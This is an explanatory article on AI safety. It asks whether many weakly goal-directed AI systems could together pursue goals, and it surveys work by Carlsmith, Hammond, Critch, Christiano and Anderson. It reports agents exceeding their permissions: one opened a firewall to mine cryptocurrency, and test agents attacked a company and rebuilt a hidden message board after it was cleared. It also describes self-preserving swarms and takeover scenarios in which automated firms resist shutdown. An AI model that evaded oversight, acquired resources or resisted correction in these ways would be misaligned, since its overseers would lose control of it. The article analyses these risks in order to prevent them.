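# Goal-seeking by groups of AI systems that are individually only weakly goal-directed

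## The question and the argument behind it

Goal-seeking by groups of AI systems is a topic in AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. The concern is that large numbers of AI systems, each with weak or narrow goals, could act through markets, organizations and computer networks to push the world toward outcomes that none of them seeks alone. Most of the older writing on catastrophic risk from AI instead considers a very capable system that has a lasting goal of its own and works against the people who built it. It is an open question how much of the worry about catastrophe depends on assuming such a system.

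In an invented example, AI systems run the food trade of a rural region. Shops' purchasing systems order each week from the cheapest reliable supplier. Wholesalers' systems set prices and minimum orders to protect the week's margin, hauliers' systems put trucks on the routes with the fullest loads, and a local social network's moderation systems bury posts that make users log off. No system has a goal that extends beyond the week, yet village shops lose their deliveries and close. When the council subsidizes a truck to one village, the neighboring route has smaller loads, so the hauliers' systems drop it. When the council caps delivery charges, the wholesalers' systems raise the minimum order beyond what small shops can meet. Residents complain online, but the moderation systems bury their posts because angry posts make people log off. An observer who knew nothing about the software might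 well conclude that somebody wanted the villages empty, and would correctly predict the next closure on that assumption.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a similar but hypothetical case, in which a group of moderation bots on a large social network steadily shifts its users' political views, although each bot only raises engagement or filters out unwanted content. In February 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues knew of no group of advanced AI agents with collective agency, meaning that an observer could predict the group's joint behavior well by treating it as one agent with a goal.

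### The classic argument

The classic argument is the case that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous because it pursues goals. Its best-known statements come from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith, who divide it up differently. Five premises do most of the work in all of them:

1. Goals: advanced AI systems pursue outcomes coherently over time.
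2. Mismatch: those outcomes differ from what people want.
3. Power-seeking: the systems acquire resources and influence, and avoid shutdown, because these help with almost any goal.
4. Capability: the systems can prevail over human opposition.
5. Resistance: people do not correct the systems in time, because the systems work against correction.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) argues that we should expect agents to develop coherent goals because incoherent preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, paying for every leg and ending no better off by his own standards. Rivals can take money from such a person. According to the expected utility theorem of economics, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it gave every outcome a score, weighted each score by the outcome's probability,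 and chose the action with the highest total. Markets and natural selection remove the irrationalities that rivals currently exploit, and Omohundro expects a system able to rewrite itself to also remove those that no rival has yet found. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) weakens this argument by pointing out that an agent loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs if it does not expect to meet anyone who will offer it bets that exploit them, and it saves the effort of repairing them.

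Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does not use the theorem and argues mainly from usefulness. He says that making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world is a general way of getting things done, especially in unfamiliar settings that leave little room for trial and error, so buyers will want systems that do it. He adds that training may produce planners even when nobody intended to build them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists economic value, accidents of training and coherence as the usual reasons for the premise, then looks for weaknesses in it.

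The mismatch premise starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Even a superintelligent system might have no final goal except calculating the decimals of pi. Bostrom acknowledges that this shows only that a mismatch is possible. Expecting one requires a further claim, such as Carlsmith's that it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would but still look good enough to deploy. Carlsmith counts a system as misaligned only if it competently pursues the wrong objective, which excludes a trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price.

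The argument that odd goals are dangerous depends on the premise that AI systems will seek power. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless designers explicitly counteract the tendency. His example is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so by its own measure almost any other outcome is better. It also has a reason to break into other computers, because more computing power would improve its play. Bostrom calls the general claim instrumental convergence, and his list of convergent aims includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

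Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that depends on certain conditions. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power only to town A, though its designers meant it to supply town B as well. This behavior is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but it is not power-seeking unless the system also, say, hacks into extra computers to route the electricity better, or resists removal. Predicting that it will do so requires assuming that the system is planning toward its bad objective in that situation, that power would help, and that its model of the world is good enough to show this. Carlsmith considers this step one of the likeliest places for the argument to mislead, because people can rely on a loose notion of planning when the prediction requires a strict one. For systems that are only weakly goal-directed, the loose notion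 may be the only one we can justify.

The arguments differ in how much capability they require. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the argument of Bostrom's 2014 book as one about a single early superintelligence that can bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. Carlsmith requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, hacking, persuasion or strategy, and he does not require one winner. He observes that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans. Many competing misaligned systems could leave people in the same position.

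The question of groups becomes pressing when we ask whether harmful systems would resist correction. Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to stay. Systems that do not seek power may do a great deal of harm, but the power they already have limits it, and they will not fight to keep that power when people step in. He therefore finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice and contain such harm before it threatened the species. This presumption is reasonable for one faulty machine but less secure for a diffuse process, and his own report contains the counterexample. To show that warnings do not always suffice, he cites climate change. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896, scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and the problem was still growing when he wrote. The resistance came from the incentives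 of the many parties that emit carbon dioxide, not from the gas itself. Carlsmith does note that harm from AI may be faster and easier to trace to its source, and these differences could make correction easier.

The argument requires all five premises to hold, so its probability is the product of each premise's probability given the ones before it. Carlsmith, using six steps, estimated a roughly 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10 percent. If a premise fails for groups of weakly goal-directed systems, the argument fails for them, but they might still cause such a catastrophe in another way. Spreading the optimization over many systems also affects some of the five premises more than others.

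### How goal-directed is goal-directed?

A system is goal-directed to the extent that it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome, and adjusts them to reach that outcome when circumstances change. Goal-directedness is therefore a matter of degree. A thermostat reliably brings a room to 20 degrees, but it has only one response to one reading. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating all day. It has no model that includes open windows, which is why Carlsmith groups thermostats with forest fires and balls rolling downhill, outside what he calls agentic planning.

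A coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running software, by contrast chooses its steps according to the outcome of earlier ones. Told to repair a failing test, it looks for the cause, tries a change and runs the test. If the change did not work, it discards it and tries another. When the test passes, the agent stops and has no further aim for the program. A planner with lasting aims is at the far end of the range. An example is a system that runs a company to produce earnings over twenty years. It can give up profit this year to gain a better position next year, and who can switch it off affects whether it achieves its aims.

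Such a planner can be made of several programs. Carlsmith sketches an automated chief executive with four parts: one system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. No single part has the goal of maximizing earnings within the law, but the whole system does because somebody designed it that way. The classic argument has therefore always allowed for a goal-directed whole whose parts don't share its goal, at least where somebody intends the whole to have that goal. Whether the same thing happens when nobody intends it is disputed.

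Even a real planner falls short of the ideal that the expected utility theorem describes, because perfect maximization takes more computation than any physical system has. Grace's essay, also posted as *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push toward an outcome in a range of circumstances without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. Everything goal-directed is therefore a pseudo-agent to some degree. The chess robot that steals computers is an extreme case, and the fact that a system tends toward winning at chess does not show that it would behave this way.

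A moderately agentic system pursues an assigned task over several steps but has no lasting goals of its own beyond that task. Developers of AI agents in 2026 mostly set out to build systems of this kind, such as software that fixes a bug, restocks a warehouse or works through a queue of reported posts, and then stops. "Moderately" means only that the system's goals end with the task. Such a system may still work on the task for a long time or do it better than any person.

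It is less certain that the agents themselves are as limited as their assignments. *Goals Without Authors*, an essay by the AI safety organization LawZero, distinguishes explicit agency, which engineers create by running a model in a loop until a task is done, from implicit agency, which nobody designed. According to the essay, models acquire implicit agency by imitating human text, which is full of people pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning then strengthens it by rewarding success at tasks. The essay's main example comes from researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, who reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a connection through the company firewall and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero is developing an alternative to such agents, so it has an interest in reading the incident as a sign of hidden drives. An agent could take processors during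 a task without having any goal that lasts beyond it. The incident is therefore compatible with the label "moderately agentic", but it makes the label less reassuring, because acquiring resources was supposed to be the mark of a more strongly agentic system.

### Goals, pressures and growth

If someone says of the rural food trade that "the system wants" the villages to close, they could mean several things, and these call for different remedies.

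It could mean that someone holds the goal. For example, one wholesaler may plan to be the region's only supplier and have set up its software accordingly. One could then, in principle, find the plan in a person or a machine. If one route is blocked, the planner will look for another, including routes that nobody has tried.

Or there may be only optimization pressure, a tendency of a system to move toward outcomes that score high on some measure, whether or not anything in it represents that measure. Biological evolution is the standard example. Suppose that shops and hauliers drop any software that costs them money compared with its rivals. After some years, this selection leaves only programs that happen to avoid small deliveries, even though no one chose that outcome and no program contains the instruction "abandon the villages". Pressure of this kind can get around an obstacle too, as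 the council discovered, but only by trying variants and keeping those that score well. It cannot accept a loss now for the sake of a later gain, because nothing in the system predicts that gain.

Runaway feedback can drive a process in one direction without any goal. Suppose one reseller's program always asks 20 percent more than a second reseller's program, while the second asks 5 percent less than the first. Each full round multiplies the price by 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14, so it doubles about every five rounds. The rise can do damage, but the programs aren't aiming for any particular price, and changing either percentage enough ends it. The survey by Hammond and colleagues also treats selection pressures, destabilizing dynamics such as feedback loops, and emergent agency as separate risk factors, though one group of systems can exhibit all of them at once.

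### Where opinions divide

There are broadly four views of what large numbers of weakly goal-directed systems add to the danger. The first is that the group can become an agent with its own goals and perhaps its own drive for power. The second is that competition can lead to global catastrophe without any agent directing it, because whoever declines to take part loses ground to those who do. The third, held by skeptics, is that numbers add no new danger beyond the familiar risk from individual misaligned systems and the familiar problems of markets and institutions. The fourth is that the number of systems is misleading, because many copies of one model act as one. Systems with the same or similar weights (the numbers that training sets) tend to make the same choice in the same situation.

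Some of these views are compatible, and someone could hold both the second and the fourth. They differ on whether the group pursues an outcome or only drifts toward it, a question for [formal tests of agency] and observation. They also differ on whether a catastrophe requires a power-seeker. Carlsmith's presumption about passive harm favors the skeptics, and those who believe in destructive competition have to explain why people would not intervene.

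Researchers also disagree about whether it is enough to align each system with the people responsible for it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has argued that the field should concentrate on situations with many AI systems and many human parties. Carlsmith disagrees, saying that a solution for single systems would leave him feeling substantially better overall. Hammond and colleagues object that perfectly aligned agents will still come into conflict if the people they serve have conflicting interests. It also matters how independent the systems are, because a thousand copies of one program may all miss an error that a thousand unrelated programs could catch.

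The last dispute is over whether corporations and states are a useful precedent. They are large, powerful, goal-directed and power-seeking, and their goals do not match those of people in general. Yet Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* that people keep the resulting problems more or less under control. If groups of AI systems are similar, the skeptics have a strong case. Carlsmith doubts that the comparison carries over, because human organizations are constrained by their reliance on human abilities and, in important ways, on human values. A corporation with no humans in it would lack both constraints.

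## The view that a group of AI systems can become an agent

Some researchers think that a group of AI systems could come to pursue a goal of its own, much as people say that a company pursues profit. Hammond and colleagues call this emergent agency. They define a behavior as emergent if a system of interacting parts exhibits it but no part does when viewed alone. Their standard example is a termite colony. One termite can't build a mound, and nobody would explain its movements by saying that it wants one. But the colony reliably builds mounds, and an observer can predict much of what it does by assuming that a mound is its goal.

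The colony has both an emergent capability and an emergent goal, but a group can have one without the other. To illustrate emergent capability, Hammond and colleagues imagine combining three narrow systems: one plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesizes chemicals. Together they could propose a compound, make it, test it and try again, and might find dangerous compounds far beyond what any one of them could reach. A standard method in reinforcement learning works similarly. An "actor" chooses actions without looking ahead and a "critic" only judges how well things are going, but together they can learn to plan over long periods. Many single systems are safe partly because their scope is narrow and they don't plan far ahead. Tests on each member would still find those limits after the group had overcome them.

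An emergent goal is an outcome that a group's behavior tends toward, and it doesn't require any new skill. Hammond and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, attribute such a goal to a group when doing so helps predict its behavior. In their example, each moderation bot can already promote or remove a post. If the posts that keep users online lean to one side politically and the posts users dislike lean to the other, the bots would shift the population's opinions. Someone who assumed that the group favored one side could then forecast next month's feeds.

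The bots are a weaker case than the termites because assuming only that each bot chases engagement leads to the same forecasts as assuming that the group has a political goal, at least until conditions change. If users' tastes reversed, bots that chase engagement would start promoting the other side, whereas a group with a political goal would look for another way to help its favorite. Hammond and colleagues call such a collective only "(seemingly)" goal-directed and don't say which their bots would do, so the example fits optimization pressure as well as it fits a goal.

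Hammond and colleagues also suggest how a group could acquire a drive to preserve itself. Agents that complete a task together may come to depend on each other, so that the loss of one stops the rest. Keeping every member running then serves the common task, even if an agent doing the same work alone would never have protected itself. This would extend instrumental convergence from single agents to groups. They add that AI agents can share information, copy themselves and update their behavior more easily than the creatures that form groups in nature. They call all this quite speculative, and emergent agency is the only risk factor in their survey without a case study. The nearest demonstration they cite is a swarm of simple robots, modeled on termites, that built large structures without central coordination, as their engineers intended.

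### General capability that appears first in a network

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), five researchers at Google DeepMind, have developed the claim about capability furthest. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills and tools. Most safety work instead assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release.

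The argument for this view starts from the unevenness of current models, which can reason at the level of a doctoral student on one problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. The software that developers build around a model to adapt it to a particular kind of work tends to increase this unevenness, because it improves performance on that work but worsens it somewhat on other work. Frontier models also cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper systems that are good enough, and this demand supports a large variety of specialized systems.

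Specialized agents become a more general system once they can delegate to one another. In one example, an agent producing a financial report has a second agent find market news and company filings, and a third extract revenue and income from the filings. A fourth writes and runs code to analyze the trends, and the first agent combines the results. None of the four could have written the report alone. Delegation also gets around limits on how much text one model can process at once and which tools it can use.

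All of this depends on easy, inexpensive communication between agents. Standard protocols now let agents find each other, call on tools and exchange work. Agents can also communicate much faster than people, and one coordinator can in principle deal with every participant directly, without layers of managers. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect collective intelligence to grow with the number of agents and the density of their connections, as far as computing power allows. General capability would come later if agents remain difficult or expensive to connect, because the network would stay sparse. It could come quickly if connecting them becomes easy and almost free, perhaps after someone introduces better software for distributing tasks. There might be no clear moment when it arrives, but the sign would be a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across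 a wide enough range of subjects.

The concern also appears in a report for the Australian government. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists as a possible failure a population of agents acquiring capabilities that no single agent has and nobody authorized.

The chance that a patchwork comes first depends on how fast single systems improve. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours, and they used this as evidence that no single model was close to general. Reid and colleagues report rapid gains since late 2024, especially in software. As single agents become more capable, a network can add less. Reid and colleagues also say that agents struggle most where nobody can quickly check the result, as in law and long-range planning. Delegation helps with such work only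 if some member is good at it, or if members together produce the missing skill, as the actor and critic do.

Two of the advantages that Tomašev and colleagues list also partly conflict. Copies of one base model should have fewer conflicting aims, which makes cooperation easier. But they also share many of the same weaknesses, so they have less to gain from dividing the work. Different tools and different further training can restore some variety, but may also make the agents' aims conflict more.

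A more serious difficulty is that the hypothesis is about capability, while the view that a group can become an agent also requires the group to have a goal. In the financial example, the goal comes from whoever asked for the report. The group is goal-directed because somebody set it up that way, as with Carlsmith's automated chief executive. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might also form without a coordinator, as agents borrow or buy skills from each other. They compare this to a financial market, where prices combine many traders' knowledge into information no single trader has. A market can do this without having a goal. However, they count a network that hires people for narrow jobs as a patchwork AGI only if the agents set the objectives. They rely on a philosophical theory of group agents for the idea that a group can have objectives distinct from its members'.

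### Attitudes that no member holds

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed that theory, and its best-known argument concerns voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take from legal scholarship the case of a court with three judges. The court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. Each judge reasons correctly from his or her own views:

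| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant is found not liable by two votes to one. If they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results, the defendant is liable, because each premise has a majority. If they vote on all three questions, the court contradicts itself by accepting both premises and rejecting the conclusion that follows from them, even though each judge's own votes are consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows the majority on every question risks contradicting itself, so to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule a majority.

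They prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If the questions include two propositions and their conjunction, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every combination of rational individual views, gives all members the same weight and applies the same rule to every proposition.

In the court's case, one judge agrees that the defendant is liable. This is unavoidable with three members and two premises, because two majorities of two must share at least one person. With a third premise, there may be no member who accepts them all. List and Pettit describe an employee-owned company that must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The employees will do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of the three employees doubts a different condition, so each opposes the purchase.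 But every condition has a majority of two to one, so if the company votes on the conditions, it will buy the device even though all its employees oppose it.

The same could happen with software. For example, three AI agents might review updates to a bank's systems. The bank's program installs an update if a majority agree that it passed its tests, a majority agree that engineers can reverse it, and a majority agree that few customers are online. If each agent doubts a different condition, the program installs an update that all three agents would have refused. An auditor who had asked each agent whether to install the update would have wrongly predicted that the program would not install it.

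Coherence over time has a similar effect. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes bear on the answer whatever its members now prefer. A group of AI agents that records its decisions in a shared file and has to act consistently with them would be in the same position. Its commitments could remain in force after the agents that made them had finished their tasks or ceased to exist.

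Anyone who knows the votes and the rule can work out the bank's result. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List accepts that members' attitudes, taken together, determine the group's attitudes. He argues only that the group's attitude on a question does not always depend on what the members think about that question. Even this limited claim matters for safety, because a check on each agent's conclusions can miss what the group will conclude.

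The dilemma shows that a group's judgments can differ from its members' judgments, but not that the group will have dangerous aims. A judgment about whether to install an update isn't a goal. The dilemma also doesn't imply that the group's judgments will differ in any particular direction. If the bank had counted the agents' votes on installation itself, it would not have installed the update. The argument also requires an organization with a procedure for reaching decisions. Somebody usually designs that procedure, and a loose population of agents trading with each other may not have one.

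### How swarms might become more ambitious

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay from August 2026, Will Anderson argues that rogue swarms, meaning swarms that act together in ways nobody authorized, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published the survey by Hammond and colleagues. A month before he wrote the essay, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks had attacked the company Hugging Face and coordinated through a hidden message board. He says the core of his argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on the indirect risk of takeover from agent swarms. The argument has three parts, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

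How groups form depends on which agents look for help. An ambitious goal takes more computing power, intelligence and access than a modest one, so an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck alone and to try to persuade or coerce others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 agents have ambitious goals. If 80 percent of the ambitious agents and 5 percent of the others get stuck, 80 ambitious and 495 modest agents look for partners. Ambitious agents then make up 14 percent of the recruiters, although they are only 1 percent of the population. Anderson expects the effect to strengthen as capabilities improve. If better agents get stuck less often, say 60 percent of the ambitious ones and 1 percent of the rest, the ambitious share of recruiters rises to 38 percent, or 60 out of 159.

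In this example, the number of ambitious recruiters falls from 80 to 60. Formation can therefore make a given swarm more likely to be ambitious without making ambitious swarms more common, although a swarm of better agents could do more damage. The effect may also be smaller than in this example, because people give better agents harder work, and an agent can get stuck on a hard assignment without having any ambition beyond it. This seems to have happened in July, when, according to Anderson, the agents mostly sought each other out after getting stuck on their assigned task. The incident supports the claim that stuck agents recruit, but it provides little evidence about ambition.

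Drift happens within a swarm that already exists. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, the agents with more ambitious goals will try harder to spread them, because they have more use for influence. Anderson considers this more speculative, and concedes that the July swarm kept its modest goal of getting the answers to its cybersecurity evaluation. The argument's weak point is the assumption that agents who try harder will succeed more. An ambitious goal might persuade fewer agents per attempt, for instance because it is further from what they are working on. Anderson leaves open whether ambitious goals spread more readily per attempt. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the risk of misaligned ideas spreading between agents is easy to mitigate for now. He suspects that it is hard to simulate ideas as contagious as those that would arise in a real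 swarm, so this result may be too reassuring.

If developers or accidents keep destroying swarms, selection will tend to leave the ones that are hardest to notice and quickest to recover. OpenAI, for example, cleared the agents' original message board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. Anderson concludes that the surviving swarms will be more persistent "and thus more ambitious", but a swarm can be persistent without being ambitious, as the July swarm was in pursuing test answers. A better argument for the link is that survival may require resources, such as spare accounts or extra copies, so repeated removal would favor swarms that happen to accumulate them. Anderson adds that reports of such incidents will enter the training text for later models and could make swarms more likely to form, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

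In both formation and drift, the ambitious goals belong to individual members. An agent whose goals end with its task has no ambitious goal to recruit others to. If Anderson is right about these two mechanisms, the result is a group of individually misaligned agents that have found each other, which is closer to the classic argument than to the termite example. He acknowledges that in July, contact with the swarm may have made each agent more misaligned, or the swarm may itself have been an agent, less aligned than its members. Selection is different because it can act on how a group is arranged. A swarm in which every agent routinely copies the message board would survive a purge better than one with a single copy, even if no agent cared whether the swarm survived.

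The evidence from July has other limits. OpenAI had turned off monitoring for the tests and used models less inclined to refuse hacking requests. Anderson calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative.

### Whether "the group wants" is only a figure of speech

A natural objection is that groups don't want anything. Saying that Microsoft intends to raise its profits may be shorthand for saying that its managers do, and saying that a swarm wants test answers may be shorthand for describing many programs. Reid and colleagues avoid implying understanding or intent even in single agents. When they write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs we would associate with planning in a person.

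List replies that we should judge such talk by whether we can explain the group's behavior without it. Economists treat firms as agents that maximize profit, and scholars of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union as strategic players in the Cold War. If the best available explanation of a group's behavior requires ascribing goals to the group, we have a provisional reason to think it really has them, just as we have reason to believe in gravity. Dennett goes further and holds that being an agent just means being "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, and holds that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both.

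For someone trying to prevent harm, predicting what a group will do may matter more than settling whether it is really an agent. If the council can predict which route will close after its next subsidy by assuming that the rural food trade "wants" the villages empty, it should use that assumption. However, List's argument covers only groups that we can't explain any other way. He excludes most crowds, such as the pedestrians on a street, and also workers on strike, even though they act together and share an intention. An AI company with a budget, records and a decision procedure would qualify much more easily than a market full of AI traders. If we can predict the outcome just as well from each program's narrow task, List's argument gives us no reason to attribute a goal to the group.

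## The view that competition can cause catastrophe with no agent behind it

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) argues that a market full of AI traders could cause human extinction even if the market has no goal. He calls a social process a "robust agent-agnostic process" if it continues regardless of which agents fill its roles. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people choosing the route at the front can swap places with those following at the back. Someone who wants to keep one walker away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

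Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent, because he thinks this would confuse more than it would help. Instead, he looks for the control loop that keeps the process on course. In a market, that loop is competition, which creates optimization pressure without a goal as firms that produce quickly expand and take business from slower ones. Some processes of this kind are useful. Critch supports a proposal for a competitive market in methods of regulating AI, which he thinks could protect people just as robustly.

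### The Production Web

Critch illustrates the danger with a fictional story. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Software firms use it to build assistants that study a company's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry adopt the software.

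Heavily automated companies close deals faster than others and begin to trade with each other. They deal in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and they include manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without input from outside companies. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers retire with generous packages.

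People lose control of the web while they are benefiting from it. Goods become cheap and plentiful. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because antitrust cases depend on showing that consumers are worse off. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer need to appease anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

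Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. If a regulator closed the leading firm, or its owners made it perfectly considerate, a competitor would take over its customers and role.

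Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, says that the structure of a market explains such an outcome better than the conduct of particular firms. He would ask whether the market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators. Critch accepts that we could also describe the catastrophe as the combined result of many agents' actions, just as we can describe a human body using either chemistry or biology. But focusing on the agents suggests giving each one a strong preference against marginalizing people, while focusing on the process suggests reducing the competitive pressure. Critch thinks both remedies are arguably necessary.

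Several stories with the same ending can illustrate robustness but can't establish it, because Critch chose the endings. The stories also depend on the assumption that inefficient companies quickly lose out to competitors. In practice, a large company with a secure market can remain inefficient for years, and customers can refuse to deal with companies they distrust.

The stories also require more agency as they go on. Moderately agentic software would be enough for the early steps, in which companies automate management and trade with each other. But by the end, people or software must be defending the facilities well. In the version with automated banks, people provide part of the defense, because governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. In a fourth version, which takes only a couple of years, the software provides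 the defense. Automated organizations plant news stories, give away houses and cars to discourage regulation, and send armed drones to make heads of state comply. These organizations seek power in the sense of the classic argument, so this version gives little support to the view that catastrophe needs no such agents.

### Would aligned firms harm their owners?

In the comments on Critch's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how shareholders could lose out if their firms' software was trying to serve them. He argued that a firm with aligned software would also automate fully, join the trading network and produce efficiently, so competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but not why the proceeds stop reaching their owners. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned software would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for the factories. An aligned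 automated chief executive would warn the board about the likely outcome. Christiano concluded that the firms in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. In his account, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. It might warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't agree to stop, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. Christiano answered that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want.

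Shareholders could also lose out without any such drift. Suppose 100 firms, each with its own group of shareholders, draw water from the same underground source. If a firm pumps more, its shareholders gain $10 million, but the extra pumping does $50 million of damage, spread evenly over all 100 groups. Only $0.5 million of the damage falls on the firm's own shareholders, so a firm that serves them will pump more. If all 100 firms do so, each group gains $10 million and loses $50 million. Economists call such a cost to others an externality, and Critch describes his scenario as a tragedy of the commons, which has the same structure. Aligned software could predict the loss and help its owners negotiate a limit, but they might not agree in time.

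Christiano also thinks that firms and countries would lose very little by looking after people. He imagines someone who saves 95 percent of their income in an economy where the average is 99 percent. He estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the person's wealth would grow by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and their share would fall by less than a third. Taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

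Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a small burden in the long run, but he expects ignoring human values to give an advantage that matters early on. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a faction within one of them puts efficiency first. That culture gradually pulls ahead, too subtly to prompt negotiations, and its rival responds by copying the faction's methods. Critch expects the efficiency-minded parts of the two cultures to cooperate well with each other and eventually overwhelm both cultures. Christiano could not see why they would cooperate this way. He argued that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold its methods, so competition would select against that sort of cooperation.

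Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that a handful of governments could stop the process. He said that governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and that honest AI advisers would tell leaders they were going to die. Critch remained worried. He put at least a 10 percent chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity dies out, and at most about a 3 percent chance on a takeover by a single system.

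Critch is right only if companies are willing to use software that is reliable enough to beat their competitors but not reliable enough to preserve human control. Dropping human checks must also bring a large advantage, or a small one that accumulates before anyone reacts, and owners and governments must fail to agree on limits even with honest advice from AI. Christiano is right only if developers can build software that stays faithful without frequent checks and loses little speed as a result, and if the people who would suffer from the outcome still have enough power to prevent it. His question also concerns only shareholders, and software that served them perfectly might still neglect everyone who owns no shares.

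### Goals that are easy to measure

Two years earlier, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had also described a slow catastrophe. The first half of the essay starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps people pursue easily measured goals far more than other goals. For example, a police force may use software to lower the number of complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. The software might do this at first by preventing crime, but eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding the force's failures.

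For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Later this task becomes too complex for human reasoning, so people hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error and therefore also pursue something measurable. Large-scale reform then has to overcome what Christiano calls "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a while.

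Competition plays a smaller part in Christiano's story than in the Production Web. It explains why states don't withdraw, but the damage comes from the gap between what people measure and what they want. Each system needs only a simple goal, though it must be good enough at predicting people to manipulate them. Christiano presents the story as a consequence of failing to solve intent alignment, the problem of building systems that try to do what their operators want. The story therefore shows how systems that are each misaligned in a mundane way could collectively cause a catastrophe without plotting together, but it doesn't show that aligned systems could. In the second half of the essay, training produces systems that seek influence for themselves, which is closer to the classic argument.

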